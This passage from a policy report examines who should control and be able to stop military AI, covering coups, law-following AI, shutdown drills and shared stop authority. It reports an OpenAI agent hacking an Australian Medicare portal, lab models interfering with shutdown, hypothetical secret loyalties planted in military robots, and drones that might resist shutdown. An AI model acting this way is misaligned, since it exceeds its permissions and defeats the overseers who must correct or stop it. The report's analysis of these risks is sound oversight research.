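Oktenli's recovery process has four parts. Before the weapon enters service, engineers and lawyers list the evidence it needs for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking. They write separate rules for losing a permission and for regaining it. They tie each permission to the evidence that justified it, so that an approval to attack a lorry lapses if the tracking software switches to a bus. Finally, testers attack the recovery rule and plot which permissions the weapon holds from moment to moment. He notes that Pentagon testing rules already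 call for tests under electronic attack and in degraded conditions, but do not explicitly call for measuring permissions over time.

He also addresses the worry that an enemy would jam continuously to create a sanctuary. He argues that leaving the weapon with full permission would not defeat the jamming and would only let it fire on bad information. He wants designers to choose in advance what the weapon can still do when jammed, such as navigate, follow a track, relay data or fly to a safe area. It might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

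This reduces the enemy's gain without removing it, since a munition that can watch a column of tanks but can't attack it has still failed in its mission. Fresh authority is also hardest to obtain when it is most needed, because the jamming that led to the loss of permission may also block the operator's reply. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition flying near civilians. A few seconds of agreement between two separate radars might be enough to restore permission for the defensive battery, while the munition's designers might require an operator's approval every time and accept that most of the munitions will come back unused on a heavily jammed day.

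## The view that systems should refuse unlawful orders

Rules fixed before deployment usually cover facts about the machine, such as its location or how well its sensors are working. Some researchers would add a rule about the orders it receives, mainly because they fear a coup. They want a drone to refuse if any commander tells it to fire on peaceful protesters or keep a parliament from meeting.

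### Why coups have needed cooperation

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. Many of the troops hesitated. Lawmakers climbed fences to get past the police, and the 190 who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited that vote partly to the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

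Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, any one of whom could ruin it by refusing, and each has a 3% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them go along is

0.97^100 ≈ 5%

Suppose 100 copies of one AI model replace the officers, and the model has the same 3% chance of refusing as each officer did. The copies will tend to respond alike to the same order, so the plot goes ahead about 97% of the time. Partial automation also helps the plotters. If machines reduce the number of officers needed from 100 to 10, the probability that all 10 comply rises to about 74%.

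Real officers watch one another, and a plot can succeed even if some officers refuse to join it. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the army went in without him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

### Machines loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), starts from this need for cooperation and considers what would happen if developers built AI more broadly capable than people. Leaders could use it to replace the soldiers and officials whose help they would otherwise need, and the check those people provide would disappear unless somebody built it into the AI.

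They describe three routes to a coup. A head of government or a general could openly replace staff with systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass the army's security tests and carry out a coup once deployed. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until the group was strong enough to take over. Plotters would not have to control every robot in the army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions.

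Davidson and colleagues want developers to make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for official use, oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's drones, a secret loyalty planted at one of them would reach only a third of the drones, though this would not help against a president who openly controlled all three.

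The argument depends on AI that can do soldiers' work, but in 2026 people still arm, fuel and repair the drones. It is strongest as a warning against automating an army first and adding a duty to refuse later, because the change will then need the consent of whoever commands the machines.

### What following the law would require

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building the duty to refuse unlawful orders into AI agents. An agent would serve the person who directs it, but only within the law. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would cause the principal trouble, as a drug smuggler might obey traffic law to avoid the police.

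In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president is losing an election campaign. Her AI advisers can pass her orders directly to the armed forces, an ability meant for crises in which she cannot reach the defense secretary. She secretly uses one of these advisers to order a team of military hacking agents to assassinate her opponent.

A human officer who received an unlawful order might fear prison for obeying it. The president who gave it might not, because in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers dispute whether that immunity covers such an order. The threat of prosecuting subordinates is therefore an important deterrent, but it cannot deter software.

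Lawsuits are also a weak check. If a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and this permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight, the prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under that law, and the state itself may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to test whether agents follow the law before deploying them, and to require a minimum score for sensitive roles. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also calls for verification before agents receive government power.

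The proposal would place legal duties on the agent without giving it rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this status, legal actorship without legal personhood, as the proposal's central innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the core of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongful injury, rather than requiring the agent to obey every law perfectly. They might let it take some legal risk where the law is unclear.

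An agent would have to find the relevant law, establish the facts, apply the law to them and decide how much doubt justifies a refusal. Language models have become much better at the legal part. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and its o3 model earned several A+ grades in spring 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. But exam questions supply the facts, so these grades do not show whether a system could establish them itself, for example whether a drone over a city could tell a crowd of protesters from an armed unit in civilian clothes.

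When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own reading or predict what a court would decide. Its own reading might be eccentric, and thousands of copies would act on it at once. Predicting a court's decision ties the agent to a recognised authority, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore some factors that could affect a ruling, such as the chance that the judge will take a bribe.

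### Refusing and resisting

Refusing means the system withholds its own help. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues covers two kinds of refusal: declining an illegal order, and declining to use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. A drone that went further and resisted might lock out its commander, disable other drones or prevent anyone from switching it off. If it had misread the law, nobody could easily correct it, and its conduct would amount to insurrection.

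If a drone merely refuses an unlawful order, a commander can still replace its model, but this takes time and help from engineers, some of whom may also refuse.

The distinction is less clear when the unlawful order is a shutdown order. Coup plotters might order an air-defence battery guarding the capital to switch off so that their helicopters can land. Shutting down would help the plotters, but staying on would mean resisting shutdown. Designers can avoid such resistance by making every system accept a shutdown from anyone with valid credentials, but then the systems could help prevent a coup only by refusing orders to act. Designers could instead require a second key, held outside the chain of command, to shut down a few defensive systems, but this would slow shutdowns when one of those systems has gone wrong.

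### The soldier's duty to disobey

Armed forces already expect soldiers to refuse some orders. Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, service members may presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk. The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. Soldiers who obey an unlawful order have a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

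After the My Lai massacre of 1968, Lieutenant William Calley claimed in his defence that his captain had ordered the killings. A court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 Vietnamese villagers, and in 1973 the highest US military court upheld the conviction. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful in every case.

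The threshold is high partly because a soldier sees little of the operation. A house that looks like a family home may be an enemy headquarters, and the officer who ordered the strike may have intelligence that the soldier lacks. An army also can't fight if every order starts a legal debate. The threshold protects soldiers too, since a lower one would expose them to punishment for obeying orders they could not have known were illegal.

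Soldiers who refuse an order because they think it is unlawful can be wrong. In 1995 Michael New, a US Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he believed the order was illegal. A court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge, which the appeal courts upheld.

Even textbook cases of illegal orders can be contested. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. In November 2025, The Washington Post reported that US forces had attacked a suspected drug boat in September and then struck again, killing two survivors. The White House said the second strike was lawful. Also in November, six Democratic members of Congress reminded troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders, and President Trump accused them of sedition.

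A machine could consult the whole law of war in seconds and has no career to lose, so designers could set a lower threshold for refusal than the one for people. But a mistake like Private New's, which removed one medic from one deployment, could ground a fleet if a shared model made it. That is a good reason to keep the threshold high, at least when the machine refuses without consulting anyone.

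### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out rules for its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and tells it not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a process widely seen as fair, such as an election; whether that power remains subject to courts, a free press or other checks; and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. The constitution forbids a few acts outright, including helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme societal, military or economic control.

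It also limits how Claude may object. The model may decline to take part, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. If someone steals the model, it should stop helping and become passive.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* uses "chain of command" to mean a ranking of instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer building a product on the model, then the user's. On a military network, the developer might be a contractor's programmer and the user a general, so the programmer's instructions would prevail. The document forbids helping with war crimes or mass surveillance, and instructs the model not to act illegally or appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. But a model can't use the ranking of instructions to determine which of two generals lawfully commands the army.

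It is unclear how far these rules apply to models used by armed forces. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and the company told Time magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same document. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the passage about soldiers and protesters applies to Claude Gov. OpenAI says its ban on the gravest harms applies to all deployments, and when it announced its Pentagon agreement, it said it would not supply models without safety training. No public test shows how either company's military models respond to an order that would assist a coup.

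### Two claimants and one fleet

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which no one has yet invoked, allows the vice president to take over from a president who is unable to serve. The vice president becomes acting president once the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments declare the inability in writing to the leaders of Congress. If the president replies that there is no inability, the vice president and a majority of the department heads have four days to disagree. If they do, Congress decides, normally within 21 days. The vice president continues as acting president only if two-thirds of both chambers agree that the president is unable to serve.

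Suppose a hostile crowd is moving towards the Capitol, and 40 armed drones, all running the same model, are circling nearby. At 2:00 p.m. the vice president announces that eight of the 15 department heads have signed a declaration, and orders the drones to close the surrounding roads. At 2:10 the president announces that he is well and that the declaration is void because he dismissed one of the eight that morning, leaving it without a majority. He orders the drones to clear the vice president's guards from the building by force. Each claimant calls the other's order insurrection, and both orders carry valid keys.

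Identifying who commands the drones would require establishing whether the dismissal took effect before the signature, whether the declaration reached Congress, and whether the acting secretary who replaced the dismissed one counts towards the majority. The last question is unsettled in law, and the other two depend on documents that either side could forge. The drones could not resolve any of the three by observation from the air.

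| Response | Result here | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the first order | The drones close the roads for the vice president | Whoever is ready to send an order first |
| Obey the higher rank | The drones attack the guards for the president | A head of government trying to stay in power unlawfully |
| Stop | The crowd and the guards settle the matter | Whoever has more armed people on the spot |
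| Refer the matter to Congress or a court | The drones wait for a ruling | Whoever can delay the ruling |

Obeying the first order is the easiest rule to program, but it has the least merit because it would reward plotters for acting early. Obeying the higher rank is effective against a rebellious colonel, but applying that rule here would require assuming an answer to the disputed question of whether the president still holds his powers.

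The forecast *AI 2027*, in a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that in an ambiguous constitutional crisis, military AI could either follow its best reading of the law or stay out and leave the response to human troops. Staying out is sensible while there are enough human troops to act, but in a largely automated army it would leave the Capitol undefended.

The Constitution assigns the question to Congress, but Congress may need weeks to answer a referral and meets in the building under threat. A court might be quicker, but judges could decline to rule because the Constitution gives the dispute to Congress. The drones would need instructions to follow until either one decided.

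One way to choose those instructions is to judge each act separately. Suppose the drones cannot determine who is right, so each order has a 50% probability of being unlawful. Attacking the guards on an unlawful order might do 100 units of harm, while refusing a lawful order to attack might do 5. The stopping rule's threshold for refusal is therefore a 5/105, or about 5%, probability that the order is unlawful, so the drones refuse to attack. Closing the roads on an unlawful order might do 5 units of harm, while refusing a lawful order to close them might do 10 because the crowd would get through. The threshold is 10/15, or about 67%, so the drones close the roads.

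That gives the vice president what she asked for, even though the drones never decided she was right. It may also be a serious mistake, because if members of Congress are still outside, closing the roads could prevent the vote that would settle the dispute. Scoring that harm at 100 lowers the threshold to 10/110, about 9%, and the drones should refuse this order as well. A better default would be to close the roads to the crowd but let lawmakers through, provided someone had planned for this and given the drones a reliable way to recognise lawmakers.

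### Programmers, forgeries and short lists

Critics of law-following AI object that it leaves constitutional judgements to programmers. In the example, whoever scored the harms influenced who would control the capital. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues raises a similar difficulty about interpretation. Designers would have to choose whether a system follows a statute's literal words or its purpose, and that choice would apply automatically and on a large scale.

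O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the alternative, relying on developers' values, is usually worse. Developers already train values into their models, and they are a small and unrepresentative group. Law at least comes from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. This is a good answer to a company that wants to enforce its own ethics, but a weaker one when the dispute is about the officials who make or interpret the law.

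The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If the department's lawyers conclude that an operation is legal, a military system that refused to carry it out would be overruling them. But if the system had to accept every such opinion, a president could remove the safeguard with a memo. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require systems that refuse to follow a president's interpretation. NSPM-11's emphasis on the chain of command suggests that the current White House would say no.

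False claims of illegality could disable an army. If thousands of weapons share a model, an enemy might stop them all with one forged court ruling that the war is unlawful. Even a genuine ruling could stop them if every system had to follow a single judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should first hear disputes over the law that governs these systems. That would reduce the influence of one eccentric judge, though a panel would still need time to meet. Designers could also have the systems treat orders as lawful by default, as human soldiers do, and ignore unverified legal claims that arrive during a mission.

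The system may also fail to refuse when it should. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an agent will follow the law, even if its developers sincerely try to make it. An army that relied on such refusals and dismissed its more independent-minded officers could end up with neither safeguard.

A legislature could answer several of these objections by approving a short list of acts that no military system may perform, whoever gives the order. The system would then not have to apply the whole law. The list might include firing on unarmed crowds, blocking legislators on their way to a vote, and guarding polling places. Federal law already makes it a crime for officers to station troops at a polling place unless they are needed to repel armed enemies. Programmers would still have to define "unarmed crowd" in terms a camera can recognise, but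 legislators would have made the political choice in public, before they knew which side it would favour. A supplier would also be in a stronger position defending refusals required by statute than Anthropic was when it defended its own limits.

The list would forbid acts largely regardless of who claimed the authority to order them, so a forged court ruling could not add to it. In the Capitol example, it would forbid the drones from keeping lawmakers out, whether the president or the vice president gave the order. It would not settle whether the drones should attack the guards, who are armed.

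Plotters would also read the list and could work around it by having human police arrest the lawmakers or by cutting off the chamber's electricity. An enemy could put a polling-station sign on a command post. Each entry added to close a gap would give the enemy another situation to imitate, so a longer list would bring back the problem of false refusals. Stopping would still favour whoever was ahead at the time, though supporters can reply that soldiers who stand aside have the same effect. In Seoul, the troops' half-hearted conduct helped the Assembly, but only because enough lawmakers had reached the chamber to vote.

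## Where the views part and what the evidence shows

Each of these views depends on facts that nobody has measured well. Banning drones from blocking legislators helps only if the drones can recognise legislators, and a commander's right to stop a faulty system helps only if somebody notices the fault.

### Recognising a malfunction in time

The view that commanders and operators should decide when to shut a system down depends heavily on their being able to see its faults. Suppliers say they know their models' faults best. Supporters of fixed conditions want a mechanism that monitors something easy to measure, such as position or time. Government control requires officials who know which systems are running and how well they work.

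In summer 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. It published the results on October 14, 2026. Seven officials said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three said they did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use. Four said no requirements for their project matched the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage continuous monitoring. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, as the review's director, Alissa Czyz, explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

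"Don't know" is a milder answer than "no", and some of the projects were at an early stage. GAO also cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even if it had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The seven who said yes were describing a plan, and their answer doesn't show how quickly the monitoring would find a fault.

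The office that should help them is small. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and a council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the number of reported AI projects at 378. The three staff don't have to review them all, because the central office writes the guidance and other parts of the department carry it out. But that arrangement makes it easier for everyone to assume that somebody else is watching. At a hearing in 2025, Representative Don Bacon said that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

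Defense Secretary Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about which harm is greater, but to apply the stopping rule, a commander would also need to estimate *p*, the probability of a malfunction, and an unmonitored system provides little evidence for that estimate.

A civilian case from Australia shows how long detection can take. Early on June 19, 2026, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took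 the portal offline that evening, and the prime minister's office heard about it on September 19, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what had happened and at least 29 more to tell the Australians, who acted five days later. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

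OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", which is close to the Pentagon's wording about unintended behaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, since the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names rather than patient records. People would probably have noticed a drone attacking the wrong village much sooner than they noticed the agent's actions. A faulty targeting model is a closer comparison because its mistakes can also go unread in a log. The headquarters in the earlier example of a frozen model would accumulate about 22 wrong recommendations in 54 days.

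OpenAI has since started to monitor its training runs in real time. Kwon said this had let the company report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but it is a single case reported by the company itself. A 48-hour delay would still be far too long for the crew of an air-defence battery, who may have only a minute to act.

Inspecting a model before use can't yet settle who should define and authorise the trigger. Arms inspectors once told apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to show that no comparable test can detect harmful behaviour in AI before it appears. The practical alternative is to plant faults in working systems and record who notices them and how soon. If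 operators found most of the faults within minutes and the supplier took weeks, the commanders' case would be much stronger. The reverse result would favour the suppliers.

### Getting a stop order through

After someone notices a fault, governments and commanders can shut the system down only if their order reaches it. Supporters of triggers built into the machine argue that a radio link is too fragile to rely on, but these triggers can also fail.

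In September 2009 the US Air Force lost its link to an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, which flew on towards the border with Tajikistan. An F-15 pilot shot out the drone's engine, and its operators then regained contact and steered it into a mountain. Using another aircraft as the off switch would be impractical against a swarm of 50 drones.

In August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its designers had sensibly programmed it to return to its airfield if this happened, but a software fault kept it from doing so, and it flew into restricted airspace around Washington. The operators took about half an hour to regain control. The helicopter was not choosing its own targets, so the accident is evidence about radio links and fallback software, not about disobedient AI.

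A model can also keep running in places the order doesn't reach. The same file may sit on a headquarters server, in a contractor's cloud and on a ship. Suppose there are 40 copies, and each has a 99% chance of receiving the order and obeying it. If the chances are independent, the probability that all of them stop is

0.99^40 ≈ 67%

so there is about a one in three chance that at least one carries on. The remedy is a complete list of copies, with a reply from each confirming that it has stopped. The Pentagon may find such a list hard to compile. EconoTimes reports that officials thought the true number of AI projects was probably higher than 378 and were still seeking information, and a single project may run many copies of a model.

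If the supplier hosts the model, the armed forces can always disconnect themselves, but only the supplier can stop it for every other user. On a classified network, the department needs the supplier only for repairs. People outside both organisations have the least control. Australian officials, for example, could not stop OpenAI's agent and could only take their own portal offline.

In laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The set-ups were artificial, and there is no public record of a deployed military system doing the same.

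Drills could settle much of this. The Pentagon could order a stop without warning during an exercise, with the radio jammed and some staff absent, then count the copies still running a minute later. By the reasoning used earlier for mines, 299 drills without a failure would give 95% confidence that a stop fails less than once in 100 attempts. The Pentagon would need to repeat at least some of the drills after a major software change. Project Agincourt's exercises would be an obvious place to start. The Pentagon could keep the results secret from enemies and still give them to the congressional committees, which now have to judge an off switch largely by its description.

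### Whose misuse is the greater danger

Supporters of government control worry most about suppliers. Suppliers that insist on limits worry about how governments and commanders might use their products, as do those who warn that AI could replace the soldiers a coup now needs. People who want conditions fixed in advance tend to worry about the AI system itself. The recorded cases give each side only a little support.

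| Whose conduct | Case | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Reported Starlink cut in Ukraine, 2022 | Possible interference in a battle; SpaceX disputes the report |
| Supplier | Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli unit, 2025 | Enforcement of the company's terms |
| Commander and crew | Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, 2003 | Error rather than misuse; three aircrew killed |
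| Government | US suspension of satellite images to Ukraine, 2025 | Deliberate pressure on a partner at war |
| Government | Martial law in South Korea, 2024 | Unlawful use of troops; no AI involved |
| Machine | Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Unintended behaviour during a test |
| Machine | Medicare breach, 2026 | Unintended behaviour with minor effects |

This list is a selection, with seven entries over 23 years. None of them involves a person using military AI to seize power, and neither of the machine cases involves a weapon. Their ranking also depends on the measure used. The Patriot crews come first by number of deaths, although nobody accuses them of misuse. The government cases are the most serious if ranked by intent, but one needed no AI and the other used an ordinary account suspension.

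Even the table's labels are open to dispute. The Medicare breach is listed under "machine" because an agent did something its makers had not intended. But OpenAI ran that agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and took about a month to report a breach it had already recorded. Someone who wanted stricter control of suppliers could reasonably move the case to the top of the table.

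The public cases are also an uneven sample. OpenAI disclosed its own breaches, and the press usually reports it when a supplier cuts off a customer, but armed forces can classify their mistakes. The single entry for commanders in the table may therefore reflect secrecy more than their actual record.

An absence of cases is weak evidence too. Suppose armies have had AI good enough to help with a coup for three years, and none has used it that way. If the yearly chance of such a coup were 63%, there would still be a 5% probability of getting through three years without one, since

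(1 − 0.63)^3 ≈ 0.05

So three quiet years can't rule out even a very high risk. Older history is better evidence about the danger from people. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful. This is a good reason to take the danger from officers and rulers seriously, but it doesn't show how much AI would add to it, and there is no similar history for machines.

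According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy redefined responsible AI to mean, in part, using models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military use. That makes sense if suppliers are the main threat, but if governments or commanders are, it removes one of the few constraints on them.

Better records would help to settle the argument. Armed forces and suppliers would have to report failures and near misses to a body that neither of them runs. They would also have to report how often they use each system, because ten faults in a million uses is a very different record from ten in a hundred. The Senate's draft defence act would create a central repository for the Pentagon's failures, though not an independent one. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian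 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Such records would take years to build, and the rarest dangers, including coups, might never produce enough cases to measure.

### The always/never dilemma

Dividing the authority among several holders is appealing if nobody can show which one is the most dangerous. Supporters of exclusive government or military control object that the holders would not agree before the missiles arrived. Nuclear planners have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s.

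The political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma in his work on the control of nuclear weapons, including *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when lawfully ordered and never to work otherwise. Measures that help with one aim tend to harm the other. Every extra lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but adds a part that may fail or a code that may not arrive when the order is genuine.

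The best-known lock is the permissive action link, a coded device built into the weapon. A crew can store, guard and load the weapon, but can't arm it until a higher authority sends the right code. Some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Different people hold the weapon and the code, so thieves or mutineers would need to get both. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. Members of Congress had visited allied bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop anyone from using them.

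Some commanders disliked the locks because they feared that a genuine launch order might fail. For decades the US Navy left them off its submarine missiles because a submarine could lose contact with its commanders in a war. It relied instead on requiring several crew members to act together. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch, which would have made the safeguard useless. The Air Force denies this.

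A similar lock for a drone might require a new code from headquarters every day. If a mutinous unit seized the drone, headquarters could withhold the code and the drone would stop within 24 hours. But a loyal brigade surrounded and jammed by the enemy would also receive no code, and would lose its drones when it most needed them. Headquarters could issue codes that last a week, which would help the brigade but also let the mutineers use the drone for up to six more days.

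The nuclear comparison has limits. Fujimoto and Benz, who choose it deliberately, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons whereas private companies are driving AI, and that a nuclear weapon is a physical object that needs large facilities while AI is digital. Unlike a lock inside a bomb, a lock on a model protects it only until somebody copies the file without the lock. Nuclear weapons are also almost always unused, so keeping one locked for another hour rarely does any harm, whereas armed forces use targeting software all day.

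### Three holders of one trigger

Suppose the commander, the supplier's engineers and a government safety office share the authority to stop a system. Each detects 80% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases when the system is working properly. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent, so one party's miss doesn't make another's more likely.

| Who must agree to stop | Real faults caught | Working systems stopped |
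|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2% | 1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14.3% |
| Any two of the three | 3 × 0.8^2 × 0.2 + 0.8^3 = 89.6% | 3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3 ≈ 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8^3 = 51.2% | 0.05^3 ≈ 0.01% |

If each of the three parties would catch 80% of real faults and wrongly choose to stop a healthy system in 5% of daily checks, letting any one of them stop it will cause a false stop about once a week. Requiring two to agree will cause one about every 138 days, and requiring all three will cause one about every 22 years. But the unanimous rule would also miss nearly half of all real faults, which is the paralysis that critics of shared authority have in mind. Requiring two of three would catch more faults and cause fewer false stops than leaving the decision to one party.

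The best rule depends on how much is lost through a false stop and through a missed one. The figures here assume a 10% chance of a fault at each check and use the losses given at the start of the report. For the language model that ranks targets, a false stop is a loss of 1 and a missed stop a loss of 20. The expected loss per check is then about 0.14 if any one party can stop it, 0.21 if two must agree and 0.98 if all three must. For the battery under attack, a false stop is a loss of 20 and a missed stop a loss of 5, which gives expected losses of 2.57, 0.18 and 0.25 under the same three rules. So any one party should be able to stop the language model, while two should have to agree before the battery shuts down. If the chance of a fault in the language model fell below about 7% per check, it would be better to require two parties to agree there too.

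These figures assume that every party always responds in time. If each does so on only 90% of occasions, its chance of detecting a fault and acting on it falls from 80% to 72%. The two-of-three rule then catches about 81% of faults, and the unanimous rule about 37%. If a battery's crew has a minute to decide, an engineer in California and an official in Washington might rarely respond in time. They could then share authority only by agreeing the conditions for shutdown beforehand and leaving the order to the crew.

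The rule for stopping can also differ from the rule for starting. A Minuteman squadron has five launch control centres, and normally two of them must send the launch command before the missiles fly. If only one sends it, a crew in another centre can cancel it. A headquarters could similarly let any one party stop its targeting model for an hour, but require two to keep it off longer or restart it early. A mistaken stop by one party would then interrupt work for an hour at most.

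### Why shared telemetry matters

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. The three parties will often rely on the same telemetry, the data that a system sends out about its own condition. If that data looks normal during a fault, all three will miss the fault.

Suppose the telemetry shows nothing wrong in 15% of real faults. Each party still catches 80% overall, so it must catch about 94% of the faults that do show up. The chance that at least one of the three notices a fault is then

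0.85 × (1 − 0.06^3) ≈ 85%

instead of 99.2%. No number of extra observers reading the same data could raise it above 85%.

False alarms can be shared too. Suppose a broken sensor makes a healthy system look faulty to everyone 4% of the time, and each party's other mistakes bring its total to the same 5% as before. Requiring two parties to agree now produces false stops about 4% of the time instead of 0.7%, and requiring all three hardly reduces that figure. An enemy who can corrupt the telemetry could also cause a unanimous false stop at will. In the extreme case, where all three parties always reach the same conclusion from the same screen, every rule gives the same 80% and 5% as a single party.

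Separate organisations do not guarantee independent judgement. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities had written the versions separately from the same specification. In a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

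To be more independent, the three parties need different evidence. The commander might use a radar or an observer that has no connection to the system. The supplier could run the same model on test questions in its own laboratory. The safety office could check a random sample of recommendations against fresh imagery and take reports from people outside the operation, such as the owner of a portal or the residents of a village. These checks cost money, and secrecy makes them harder, because a supplier that can't read logs from a classified network may have to rely on a summary from the department. If the department wrote that summary from the commander's telemetry, the supplier's agreement would add almost no independent evidence.

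The armed forces could measure how much the parties' judgements overlap by planting 100 faults during exercises and recording which ones each party missed. If each party missed 20 and the misses were independent, all three would miss the same fault about once. With the shared telemetry in the example, all three would miss the same 15 or so.
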